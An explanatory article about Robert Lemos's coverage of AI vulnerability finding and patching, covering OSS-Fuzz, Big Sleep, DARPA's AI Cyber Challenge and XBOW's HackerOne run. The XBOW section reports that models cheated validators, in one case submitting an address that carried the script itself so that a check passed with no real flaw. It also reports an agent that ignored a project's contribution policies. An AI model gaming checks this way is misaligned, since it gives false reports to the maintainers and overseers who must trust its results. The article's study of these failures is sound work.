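# Robert Lemos's reporting on AI that finds and fixes software flaws

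## Who Robert Lemos is and how he covers software flaws

Robert Lemos is a technology journalist who specialises in computer security and writes mainly for the trade publication Dark Reading. He was a research engineer before he became a journalist. According to his SC Media biography, he has more than 25 years of experience in journalism and has written for more than two dozen outlets, including CNET News.com, MIT's Technology Review and Wired News. Since at least 2013 he has occasionally written about software that looks for flaws in other software and sometimes repairs them. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code that can read and write both, now do much of this work in projects such as Google's OSS-Fuzz and Big Sleep, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the startup XBOW.

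He also analyses data himself, using the programming languages Python and R, and Dark Reading mentions his analyses of annual vulnerability trends and of the shortage of security workers. In a 2016 eWeek story, he reported on researchers who disputed the common claim that data breaches were increasing, and he pointed out that their data was limited: records of more than 1,100 incidents at the US Department of Energy, with only seven variables, two of them redacted. In 2003 he won a Sigma Delta Chi award from the Society of Professional Journalists for covering Blaster, a self-spreading program that infected Windows computers that summer. eWeek also lists honours from the SANS Institute, a security training body, in 2010 and 2014.

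### Flaws, and two ways of finding them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner does not allow. The security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* that only some bugs are vulnerabilities, that attackers could exploit only some of those, and that they discover and use even fewer. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers have not yet had a chance to fix. A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

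Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities in the companies' products. Someone then has to triage the reports by checking which are real and which matter most. In open-source projects, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, do the triage and must also write or accept the fixes. A false positive, a reported vulnerability that turns out not to exist, wastes their time.

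The older automatic method, fuzzing, tests a program by feeding it many malformed or random inputs and watching for crashes. Suppose a program displays pictures with captions, and one byte in each picture file gives the caption's length. The program reserves 16 bytes of memory for the caption but copies in as many bytes as the length byte specifies, without checking that the number is 16 or less.

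A fuzzer might start from an ordinary picture file, 1,000 bytes long with a five-letter caption. It puts a random value into one randomly chosen byte, opens the altered file in the program, and repeats. About one try in 1,070 will put a value above 16 into the byte that stores the caption's length. The program then writes past the end of the caption's 16-byte space, and if the tester has switched on a tool that watches memory, the program stops at once. At a thousand tries a second, this takes about a second. The fuzzer produces a file that crashes the program again whenever anyone opens it, but a person still has to work out why.

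An LLM given the same source code can work from the text without running the program. The code sets aside a 16-byte space and then copies in data whose length comes from the file, without first comparing that length with 16. The LLM can then write a report that names the line, the cause and a likely repair. But another part of the program may reject every file with an overlong caption before the copying starts. If the model misses that check, its report is a false positive, and it may read just as well as a true one.

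The fuzzer has a different weakness. Suppose the program looks for a caption only when the file contains a particular four-byte marker, and the starting picture lacks it. Guessing the four bytes succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries, whereas a model can find the marker in the source code and write a file that contains it. Testers get round the problem with better starting files and with fuzz targets, small pieces of code that pass a fuzzer's inputs to one part of a program. This preparation takes many hours before each run, according to CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), and the Polish team is building a system to automate it. Google has used LLMs to write fuzz targets since 2023, according to its *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024).

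So the two methods work fairly well together. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how earlier models, which read code without running it, made things up and lost track of the many paths a complex program can take. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, and an LLM agent can also write and run its own tests. In the caption example, a model that suspects a flaw in the copying line can make a picture with a 200-byte caption and open it to see whether the program crashes.

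In 2006 the researcher HD Moore wrote a simple fuzzer for web browsers and found hundreds of ways to crash Internet Explorer, according to The Register's *Browser crashers warm to data fuzzing* (2006). He traced the crashes to more than 50 flaws and said a handful of them could give an attacker control of a visitor's computer. Microsoft initially found that these were "stability issues and not security vulnerabilities". Both sides accepted that the crashes happened but disagreed about what an attacker could do with them, which can't be settled by counting crashes.

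### Automatic repair before language models

Lemos was covering machines that find and fix software flaws well before ChatGPT. Lemos (2013), in *DARPA Announces Grand Challenge for Automated Cyber-Defense*, reported that the Pentagon's research agency had launched a contest for systems that could defend a network by generating their own security patches. Seven teams competed for nearly $4 million in prizes at the final in August 2016. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) announced that the preliminary winner was Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure. Before the final, Lemos (2015), in *DARPA Project Uses Big Data to Find, Fix Software Security Flaws*, described DeepCode, a machine-learning system that Draper Laboratory was building with Andrew Ng's group at Stanford to search terabytes of code for flaws and repair them.

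His fullest early treatment came that July in *Researchers Look to Bots, Big Data to Fix Software Flaws* (Lemos, 2015), which covered DeepCode alongside Code Phage, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that repairs one program with code from another. A companion tool, DIODE, first finds a memory overflow, the same sort of error as in the caption example. Code Phage then takes two inputs, one that triggers the error and one that does not, and tries both on a library of other programs to find a suitable donor. It transfers the needed code from the donor into the faulty program and checks that the patched version works. In the caption example, it would find another picture viewer that rejects overlong captions and borrow its length check. The example is realistic, since Code Phage worked on programs that process image formats such as JPEG and PNG.

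The MIT team reported fixing 10 errors in 7 programs, at two to ten minutes each. After giving these figures, Lemos cited a practice principal at HP Fortify, a company that sold code-analysis software, who thought a fully automatic find-and-fix system would be hard to build and warned of "garbage-in, garbage-out" if the borrowed code was poor. That is a fair worry, though HP Fortify was selling a rival approach. Lemos raised two more difficulties without attributing them to anyone. Tools that scan complex code often produce false positives, which is why many of them look for only one or a few classes of flaw. Copying code from other people's programs, some of it possibly under copyright, would also probably cause legal trouble.

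### The README article on defenders and AI

Lemos's most useful piece on the first wave of LLM products is *How defenders are experimenting with artificial intelligence*. README, a publication of the security-testing company Synack, lists the article under his name. It is undated but almost certainly from mid-2023, because Lemos wrote of "the months since the launch of ChatGPT" and cited a research paper that the security company Sophos had released in May. SiliconANGLE's *What to know about AI at this year's RSA Conference* (2024) also dates the AI-dominated edition of RSA, the security industry's big annual gathering, to 2023.

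The summary above the article reads, "underneath the hype, some real changes are in the works." It also puts the conference in May, while Lemos's own text puts it in April. Editors often write such summaries, and the slip suggests that one did here, so the remark about hype is weak evidence of what Lemos thought compared with the body of the article.

Most of the changes he treated as real saved analysts' time. He opened with Sophos, which had used a version of GPT-3, the model family behind ChatGPT, to sort web domains into categories and to train smaller, cheaper models for the same job. Another Sophos model caught 82% of phishing emails and 90% of fraudulent business emails, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Sophos president Joe Levy told Lemos that such systems would "augment human analysts" and not necessarily replace them. At Kaspersky, machine-learning systems classified a third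 of the 433,000 security events that one of the company's services handled, and people vetted the other 292,000. Only a small part of the article covered finding and fixing flaws. A Veracode product suggested code changes to repair security problems, and GitLab was using LLMs to explain vulnerabilities and help write tests for them.

Halfway through the article, Lemos turned to the failures. The models are long out of date, but this part holds up best as an example of method. Endor Labs, which checks the open-source components that companies build into their software, had asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,874 pieces of code was malicious. The model could explain what the code did, but Henrik Plate, a researcher at the company, said it was wrong about as often as it was right. Adding a comment that described the code as image manipulation could flip the verdict. Kaspersky had tried ChatGPT on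 the traces that intruders leave on a computer. It recognised common hacking tools such as Mimikatz, but missed a sign of the WannaCry ransomware and marked a legitimate part of Windows as malicious. It flagged 74 events, with a false positive rate of 20%.

Plate kept using the model anyway. When it was right, he could paste its explanation into a report. He let it produce only things he could check himself, and told Lemos that anyone who uses AI should be able to check its results. The article also reports that Kaspersky's scan cost $15 to $25 per machine. A query to a ChatGPT-type model cost 0.3 to 1 cent, which adds up quickly for a company that wants to assess every web domain its users visit. Sophos had cut its costs by using "student" models 175 times smaller than the original.

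### Reading a reporter's judgement

News reporters seldom state their own opinions, so readers have to infer them. The safest evidence of Lemos's views is the claims he doesn't attribute to anyone else. One such claim is a modest forecast near the end of the README article, where he wrote that AI "looks ready to help reduce the deluge of data" facing analysts, but that people would remain critical to the work.

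The three people Lemos quoted in 2023, Levy, Plate and Victor Sergeev of Kaspersky, all worked for companies that sell security products, and he quoted no customer or academic. This is weaker evidence of bias than it might seem, because Plate and Sergeev supplied the most damaging numbers in the piece. They had little to lose by being candid about another company's model, but they had also run the experiments and could say exactly where the model went wrong.

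The third clue is the order of the material. Both long pieces begin with the builders and their results and raise the problems later. The 2015 piece ends with Jothy Rosenberg of Draper Laboratory, who was building DeepCode and argued that automation could keep vulnerabilities out of software, while the 2023 piece ends with Sergeev, who advised companies not to rush. Two articles for two outlets are weak evidence that Lemos had grown more cautious, and an editor may have influenced either ending.

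README lists fifteen of Lemos's articles with a line on each. Many are about what happens after someone finds a flaw, including developers' continued use of vulnerable open-source components, a new version of the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities, and the 2024 backlog at NIST, the US standards agency that ranks their severity. The headlines and summaries show what he covers but not much about how he weighs it. One summary includes the question of whether moving to programming languages that prevent memory errors will "be enough", but that question could be his or an editor's.

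### Four questions for any claim

Claims about automatic bug finding are often presented as a single impressive number. Four questions help judge such claims, and Lemos's articles show why each is needed.

The source of a claim matters because developers choose which results to publish, and a company whose product contains the flaws has reasons to play them down, as the dispute between Moore and Microsoft showed.

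The Code Phage team had presented its results at an academic conference on programming languages, so other researchers had probably reviewed the paper. Sophos's detection rates, by contrast, came from the company itself. SiliconANGLE observed that nearly every vendor at the 2023 RSA Conference advertised AI, and that few visitors had the knowledge to verify the claims.

The number of false reports depends heavily on what the percentage is a percentage of. Suppose that one email in a thousand is phishing, and that Sophos's 0.1% is the share of harmless mail its model flagged. In a million emails, the model would catch 820 of the 1,000 phishing messages and also flag 999 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If Kaspersky's 20% means a fifth of the 74 flagged events, about 15 of those alarms were wrong, a smaller share than in the invented Sophos example. Vulnerability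 reports need the same care, and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW advises against accepting a language model's vulnerability report without checking it, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

The number of flaws fixed matters because attackers can still exploit a vulnerability that has been found but not repaired, and publishing it can increase the risk. Code Phage does well on this measure because its whole purpose was repair, and it patched 10 errors. However, the researchers made and tested those patches themselves, and Lemos did not report whether the maintainers of the seven programs ever adopted them.

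## Google's AI bug finders and DARPA's contest

Lemos wrote about automatic repair again in February 2024, in Dark Reading's *AI-Generated Patches Could Ease Developer, Operations Workload*. Google had announced that its Gemini model could fix 15% of the bugs that its sanitizers found. Sanitizers are tools like the memory watcher in the caption example. In one sentence Lemos credited the LLM with detecting the bugs, but elsewhere in the article he made clear that the sanitizers found them and the model wrote the fixes.

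He called the 15% "a small but significant efficiency gain", since developers often leave such bugs alone. Jan Keller, who co-wrote Google's paper, told him that engineers would rather write new features than go back to old sanitizer bugs. Eitan Worcel, whose startup Mobb automates code fixing, thought the main advantage was that Google could test the patches automatically, because developers would otherwise have a backlog of unchecked patches instead of bugs. Chris Eng of Veracode said that narrower tools did better, and Lemos had already mentioned that Veracode had built one.

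The test was fairly weak, though. Lemos wrote that a patch passed if the software compiled and kept running, and Keller added that the system also checked whether the bug was still there. A patch could pass both checks and still break something else, for example by making the picture viewer drop every caption. Eran Livne of Qualys told Lemos that this is customers' biggest worry about any patch. DARPA's contest later gave some idea of how often AI-written patches pass the tests and are still wrong.

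### OSS-Fuzz and the 26 vulnerabilities

Lemos does not seem to have written about the best-known AI result from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, so the patching story is his closest piece. By 2023 OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 10,000 security bugs. However, Google admitted in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that the service covered only about 30% of a project's code on average. Nobody had written fuzz targets for the rest, and a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it never runs.

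Google's system picks a function that the existing tests barely cover. It prompts an LLM with the function's source code and some information about the project to generate a fuzz target. If the target doesn't compile, the system sends the compiler errors back to the model to fix. Once a target compiles, the fuzzer runs it and the system measures whether it reached any new lines of code. In 2024 Google extended the system so that the model could also repair targets that compiled but failed as soon as they ran.

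Suppose the picture viewer has a separate function for printing captions, and the old fuzz targets only open pictures on the screen. A model could write a target that passes random captions straight to the printing function, so the fuzzer would test new code from the first try. But the new target might pass the function something that the real program never would. If that caused a crash, the fault would be in the target, and a report of the crash would be a false positive.

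Google (2023) could report only that a model-written target had found a known vulnerability again. In January 2024, Google (2024) reported experiments on more than 300 projects, which increased line coverage by as much as 29% in 160 of them and found two new vulnerabilities. By that November, the total had risen to 26 new vulnerabilities. According to SC Media, the new targets had by then covered more than 370,000 extra lines in 272 projects, or roughly 14,000 new lines for each vulnerability found. All 26 came from targets written by code-bison, a model that was already old.

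The most prominent of the 26 was CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The flaw could make a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Google believed the flaw was about twenty years old and the existing human-written targets could not have found it. This is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence of danger, because OpenSSL's developers rated the flaw as low severity.

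Google chose which results to announce, but OpenSSL's developers accepted this one and fixed it, so readers don't have to rely on Google's account alone. The figure of 26 includes only successes. To judge the burden of false reports, readers would also need to know how many crashes were caused by bad fuzz targets.

### Big Sleep and the search for variants

Dark Reading ran at least two stories about Big Sleep, an LLM agent built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for zero-days. Elizabeth Montalbano wrote the news report, "Google: Big Sleep AI Agent Puts SQLite Software Bug to Bed". In November 2024, Lemos's "AI & LLMs Show Promise in Squashing Software Bugs" considered what might happen once many people had such tools.

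Programmers who make a mistake in one place have often made a similar one elsewhere, and fixing the first can leave the second untouched, so attackers read new patches for clues. Google's researchers used the same approach for defense by giving their Big Sleep agent a recently patched flaw and asking it to review recent changes to the code for something similar, as SecurityWeek explained. The team thought this task suited the models of the time because a known flaw gave them a definite place to start.

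The target was SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite numbers the columns of a table and uses −1 for a special column, the rowid. One function did not allow for this and used the −1 as a position in a list, so it wrote to the memory just before the list. The overflow in the caption example writes past the end instead. The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had started from a large code change only loosely related to the bug. Even with the agent's explanation, the researchers at Google Project Zero (2024) did not find it trivial to work out how to trigger the flaw. Google reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

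The researchers called their results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well. Lemos gave this caveat only half a sentence, reporting that Tim Willis, the head of Project Zero, said specialised fuzzers would likely have found the bug but take a lot of manual tuning. Montalbano left the caveat out and focused on what fuzzing misses.

SecurityWeek reported that Google had tried to find the same bug by fuzzing and failed. That fits with the caveat, because SQLite's existing fuzz targets either left out the faulty code or used an older version of it. Someone would have had to write a better target before fuzzing could find the bug, and Google's OSS-Fuzz team was using a model to write targets.

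Lemos also left out Google's claim to a world first, which Montalbano quoted, but he repeated the researchers' description of the SQLite flaw as their first find in "production code". This could mislead readers, because the code belonged to a real and important project but had not yet been released to users.

Lemos was more interested in what companies would do with the tools. He opened with experts' forecast that AI would probably raise the yearly count of vulnerabilities before it reduced the number that reach the public. The surge in AI findings in 2026 confirmed the first part of that forecast. Willis expected defenders to gain more than attackers because defenders need to search code at scale. Chris Wysopal of Veracode thought the real gain would come from fixing flaws. He argued that finding them is a huge data problem, but once you know what a bug is, "fixing it is relatively easy"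 and usually takes about a dozen lines.

Lemos ended the article with a doubter, Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence. GreyNoise had used AI to spot two zero-days in internet-connected cameras, and the manufacturer fixed two models but not others that probably had the same flaws. Rudis accepted that the technology worked but expected little benefit until software makers and buyers had different incentives. This is the best objection in the article, and better tools for finding flaws do not address it. Still, all four people Lemos quoted worked for companies that build such tools, and he did not quote anyone from SQLite.

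Google made a larger claim about Big Sleep in July 2025. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote about another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* (2025). Google said that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they were close to using it. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) reported that it affected every version of SQLite before 3.50.2 and had a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The flaw itself is easy to confirm, but the claim about the attackers is harder to confirm because Google refused to tell SecurityWeek how Big Sleep had stopped them.

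In August 2025 Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities in open-source projects such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. It said that the agent had found and reproduced each one without help, and that a human expert had checked each report before Google sent it. This review partly explains why maintainers saw few bad reports, but Google did not say how many reports the reviewers had rejected.

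Maintainers also had to do the repairs. ReversingLabs reported that FFmpeg's developers patched a Big Sleep finding that autumn in code for displaying a 30-year-old video game, then complained publicly that "trillion dollar corporations" were searching hobbyists' code and expecting volunteers to fix it. Big Sleep did well in these cases on the last of the four questions, the number of flaws fixed, but other people did most of the work.

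### The AI Cyber Challenge

Lemos does not seem to have written an article on DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. His Big Sleep story has one sentence on Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and other institutions, whose system had found and patched "a bug in SQLite". This agrees with DARPA (2024), which reported that one real flaw was found in the semifinal, whereas Montalbano credited Team Atlanta with finding six.

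The contest required fully automatic systems. Kim, Min and colleagues explain in *PatchIsland* (2026) that teams could not touch their systems after deploying them. Seven teams reached the final, which ran for about 143 hours. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. Most of the flaws were handmade imitations of old vulnerabilities. The organisers could not reuse the originals because the models' training data might have described them.

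The fullest account of DARPA's contest is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and members of three teams, one of them the winner. A team could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a patch, and 1 for correctly judging a report from a code-analysis tool. Correctly grouping the evidence about a single flaw earned up to 7 points, but a wrong grouping could lose as many. Most submissions lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. The organisers set these weights by how much of a developer's time each item would save or waste.

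They also cut a team's score if too many of its submissions were wrong. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 50% of the time lost 6% and one at 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. Fewer than half of the security company Theori's submissions were correct, and this seemingly lenient penalty dropped it from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits. The difference in prize money was $1.5 million.

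### What the published figures count

Reports of the final give two detection rates, 77% and 86%, because they divide the same 54 detected flaws by different totals. At the awards ceremony, Carney put the number of planted flaws at 70 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The organisers later corrected this to 63, according to an editor's note at the end of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The correction also changed the patching rate.

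| | Semifinal (2024) | Final, as announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The correct figures are 86% and 68%. DARPA in one place described the second as the share "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. These figures combine the results of all seven teams, and no single system did as well. Some of the improvement since the 2024 semifinal may come from a rule change. In the semifinal, a team had to trigger a flaw itself before its patch could count, and the final dropped that requirement.

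DARPA reported a cost of about $152 per "competition task", which Carney's slides define as one successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on someone else's bug report. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a bounty pays for a new vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw they found. Even that is only a rough guide, since seven teams were hunting for the same flaws and the money also paid for the patches.

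The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched, and a daily.dev summary of Helen Woeste's article for the Open Source Security Foundation gave 27. The later totals probably include flaws that reviewers confirmed after the ceremony, as they were still reporting flaws to maintainers. As with Code Phage, the patch counts cover the builders' own patches, whether or not maintainers adopted them.

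### Planted flaws and real ones

The organisers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could count the misses. All seven systems missed nine of them. Some lay behind several steps of encryption, where the models' small errors added up. Others were hard to tell apart because they made the program hang in almost the same way. Google could not have done the same for Big Sleep, because nobody knows how many flaws SQLite still contains.

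Zhang and colleagues also compared the contest systems with a simpler method by running ordinary fuzzers on the same programs. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, which lends some support to the Big Sleep team's caveat. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzers missed, and the researchers credit LLMs with most of this advantage. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code, a head start similar to the one Big Sleep had.

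The results on patches are more worrying. The researchers gave the 63 flaws to two ordinary coding agents and had experts read every patch that passed all the automatic tests. Of these patches, 20 of the 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code (38%) and 26 of the 57 from the other agent (46%) were wrong. Some put a limit on an endless loop without removing its cause, and one gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. The two top teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Wysopal's remark that fixing is relatively easy therefore looks too optimistic for the models of 2025. Google's 15% might have been lower if experts had read every patch, since its test was weaker than the contest's.

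The contest's planted flaws were limited to those the organisers thought of, and at least three carried a label that gave them away and made them easy to delete. Reliability also affected the scores so much that they are a poor guide to skill. One challenge, the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and may have knocked out two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system could have finished in the top three by applying only standard techniques without breaking down.

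Google's announcements are stronger evidence than the contest results. Nobody had prepared OpenSSL or SQLite for the test, and their maintainers agreed that the flaws were real and fixed them. A contest score can't show that maintainers will accept a tool's reports.

When the finalists moved to ordinary software, they had to change their systems to look for real flaws and to write reports for people instead of a scoring program, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, and DARPA had paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million it had set aside for this work. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, has published its own tally of 62 discoveries since the contest, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

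## XBOW, false bug reports and the backlog of fixes

XBOW, a startup founded in 2024, builds an AI penetration tester, a program that does the work of people whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. In 2025 XBOW had outsiders judge the tool's bug reports by entering it on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other businesses and ranks the people who send in reports. The tool became the first non-human to top the US ranking.

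XBOW had started with security puzzles and its own benchmark, then moved on to open-source programs whose code the tool could read, according to the company's *The Road to Top 1*. On HackerOne, the tool had no source code and could examine only what any outsider could see of a live website. The owners of those sites judged each report, a check that neither a benchmark nor DARPA's contest could offer. By August, the tool ranked first in the world for the second quarter, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne*. TechSpot reported that the tool's reputation score, which HackerOne uses for the ranking, was nearly 25% higher than that of its closest human rival.

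### Why XBOW checks its own model

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on AI at XBOW, explained the method at the Black Hat security conference that August. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, for the same reason that most alarms were false in the invented Sophos example.

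Vulnerabilities are rare too. Suppose a website has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and only one of them has a flaw. A model that classifies each place correctly 99% of the time will probably find the flaw, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms.

A model can still report false bugs when it is allowed to run commands to confirm its suspicions. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that read the password file on its own machine because of a quoting mistake in its command, though it seemed to have read a secret file on the target's server.

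XBOW therefore asks the model for evidence and checks it with an ordinary program that uses no AI. Suppose the target is a photo-sharing site. The testers put a long random string, called a canary, in one user's private album and have the agent work from another user's account. If the agent returns the string, it must have got into the album, since nobody could guess the string.

XBOW could not plant canaries on other companies' live websites, so its checking programs there looked for the effects of exploiting a flaw. Many of its findings were cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. The agent supplies a web address that should trigger the flaw, and the checking program opens it in a browser and checks for an agreed message on the right site. For a flaw that gives access to a database, the agent supplies one request that should make the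 database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five, and the program sends both and times them.

The checks can also have flaws, and Dolan-Gavitt described three occasions when a model got round one. In the simplest case, his team had forgotten to check what kind of address the agent submitted. The agent submitted one that contained the script itself, so the message appeared even though the website had no flaw. Dolan-Gavitt commented on his slide that cheating is easier than finding a previously unknown flaw.

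A stricter check also misses more real flaws. If an agent reports that it can read any file on a server, the checker can require either one request that returns a standard system file or a script that fetches any file the checker names. The script is harder to fake, but it is also harder to supply even when the flaw is real. Canaries can mislead as well, because some home storage devices are designed to let their owners read every file. A general-purpose program also has trouble recognising flaws that let users break a site's own rules about who may do what.

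The talk's title is therefore slightly exaggerated. XBOW also acknowledges in its article that its validators sometimes use a language model, and Dolan-Gavitt said these models could not yet be trusted to confirm their own findings. He added that this might change, since Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work. His warning was about the models of 2025. When real flaws are rare, a larger share of any model's reports will be false, but a much more accurate model would raise far fewer false alarms.

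### What happened to the 1,060 reports

XBOW's article says the tool submitted "nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities". It then lists outcomes that add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged, meaning acknowledged but not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

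Of the reports, 130, or one in eight, had led to repairs. Companies had acknowledged another 303, bringing the total to 433, or 41%. XBOW explained that most of the 303 went to disclosure programs, which had accepted that the problem existed but taken no further action.

XBOW's results look better when measured by accuracy. Leaving out the 158 reports that were new or awaiting review gives 886. Companies had judged nearly all of these, but XBOW's own team had closed most of the 36 marked not applicable. A duplicate normally describes a real flaw that someone else reported first, so it shows that the tool was right even though it is of no use to the company. If duplicates are included, 641 of the 886 reports (72%) were probably correct. The other 245 were marked informative or not applicable, but not all of them were false positives. XBOW said many of the informative ones concerned other suppliers'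 software or kinds of flaw that the company's rules excluded. The share of false positives among the 886 was therefore probably below 28%, though the published counts do not show how far below.

By XBOW's own count, program owners had confirmed fewer than half of its submissions as new problems, which is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". The article also mentions "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" a few paragraphs before giving the figure of 1,060.

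NYU Tandon's summary gives a quite different number, crediting the tool with reporting 285 vulnerabilities. No combination of the outcomes in XBOW's list adds up to 285, so it may be an earlier count or one limited to certain programs. The summary names no reporter or publication, and it is unclear whether Lemos covered XBOW. A journalist who used 285 instead of 1,060 would make XBOW look like a very productive human rather than something new. The 130 resolved reports are the best evidence that XBOW's work had made anyone safer by the time of the article.

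### Human help, small bugs and volume

People worked with language models to sort out which websites each bounty covered and what the rules allowed, but one program still expelled XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners. XBOW's security team read every report before submitting it. Noor Al-Sibai of Futurism described this vetting as the company's protection against the model making things up.

XBOW replied that "all findings were fully automated" and that its staff reviewed them only because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about finding flaws, but a weaker defence of the accuracy figures, because XBOW did not say how many reports its reviewers rejected. Google did not give that number for Big Sleep either.

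HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins supported the complaint about small bugs, telling CyberScoop in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that XBOW had found many flaws of low to medium severity. XBOW's figures for its last 90 days are consistent with this: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so two-thirds were medium or low. These ratings cover 885 reports, more than twice the 433 that companies had accepted as new, so many must belong to duplicates, rejected reports or reports still under review. The figures therefore don't show that XBOW found 54 new critical vulnerabilities.

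When a user called summarity posted *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* to the forum Hacker News, Dolan-Gavitt joined the discussion. He said the flaws were real and many were critical, and agreed that many were cross-site scripting. At Black Hat, he described a separate XBOW project on open-source web applications, in which cross-site scripting made up 52% of the reported flaws. About 6% let an attacker run commands on the server, which is usually far worse than cross-site scripting.

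Another commenter on Hacker News objected that the ranking rewarded volume. HackerOne counts severity as well as quantity, so worthless reports alone would not have taken XBOW to the top. But the tool could scan thousands of web applications at once, which no human competitor can do, and XBOW had built a system to choose the targets most worth testing. The ranking therefore shows that the tool could find many accepted flaws with little effort, but it is poor evidence that the tool was better at hacking than the people ranked below it.

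Waisman wrote that the ranking had never been the goal, and XBOW stopped pursuing it the same month it announced that it ranked first in the world. He also said the tool "augments teams" and does not replace testers. Joe Levy of Sophos had made a similar point to Lemos two years earlier. In March 2026, investors put another $120 million into XBOW and valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026).

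In a smaller project, Joseph Thacker and a partner known as JD spent five months building a bug-hunting agent. Their first version filled a dashboard with vulnerabilities, most of which then disappeared. PentesterLab (2026) reported the project's results that July. Of 126 reported vulnerabilities, 77 were accepted or still in triage, 35 were duplicates, and companies closed the other 14 as informative or not applicable. Those 14 are 11% of the total, compared with 23% for XBOW. Thacker and JD had the benefit of a year's improvement in models, so the lower rate does not prove that their method was better. Of the 126 findings, 88 were of high or critical severity, so an AI bug hunter need not be limited to minor flaws.

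### Maintainers and junk reports

Unlike XBOW, many people who send in AI-written reports have no staff to check them and no reputation to protect. A model can produce a convincing report in a minute, but a maintainer may need hours to establish that the flaw it describes does not exist. Maintainers call such reports "AI slop".

The best-known victim is curl, a free program that transfers data across the internet and runs on a huge number of devices. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the project stopped taking reports through HackerOne and ended its cash rewards. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, hoped that without the money people would have less reason to send junk reports. Large companies such as Microsoft and Google suffer less because they can pay people to sort the reports, while most open-source projects depend on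 a few volunteers.

Stenberg is not against the technology. His slides for a talk in February 2026, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, set "AI slop security reports" beside "awesome AI tool finding bugs", and both reach the same inbox. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) has examples of each. One agent ignored a project's policies when it sent a contribution, then posted an apology the next day. The security company Aisle, meanwhile, had used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, the encryption library in which Google's fuzzing had found a twenty-year-old bug. Stanislav Fort, Aisle's chief scientist, said no machine could have found them before. He has a product to sell, but finding three new flaws in OpenSSL is still valuable because it is among the most heavily examined programs in the world.

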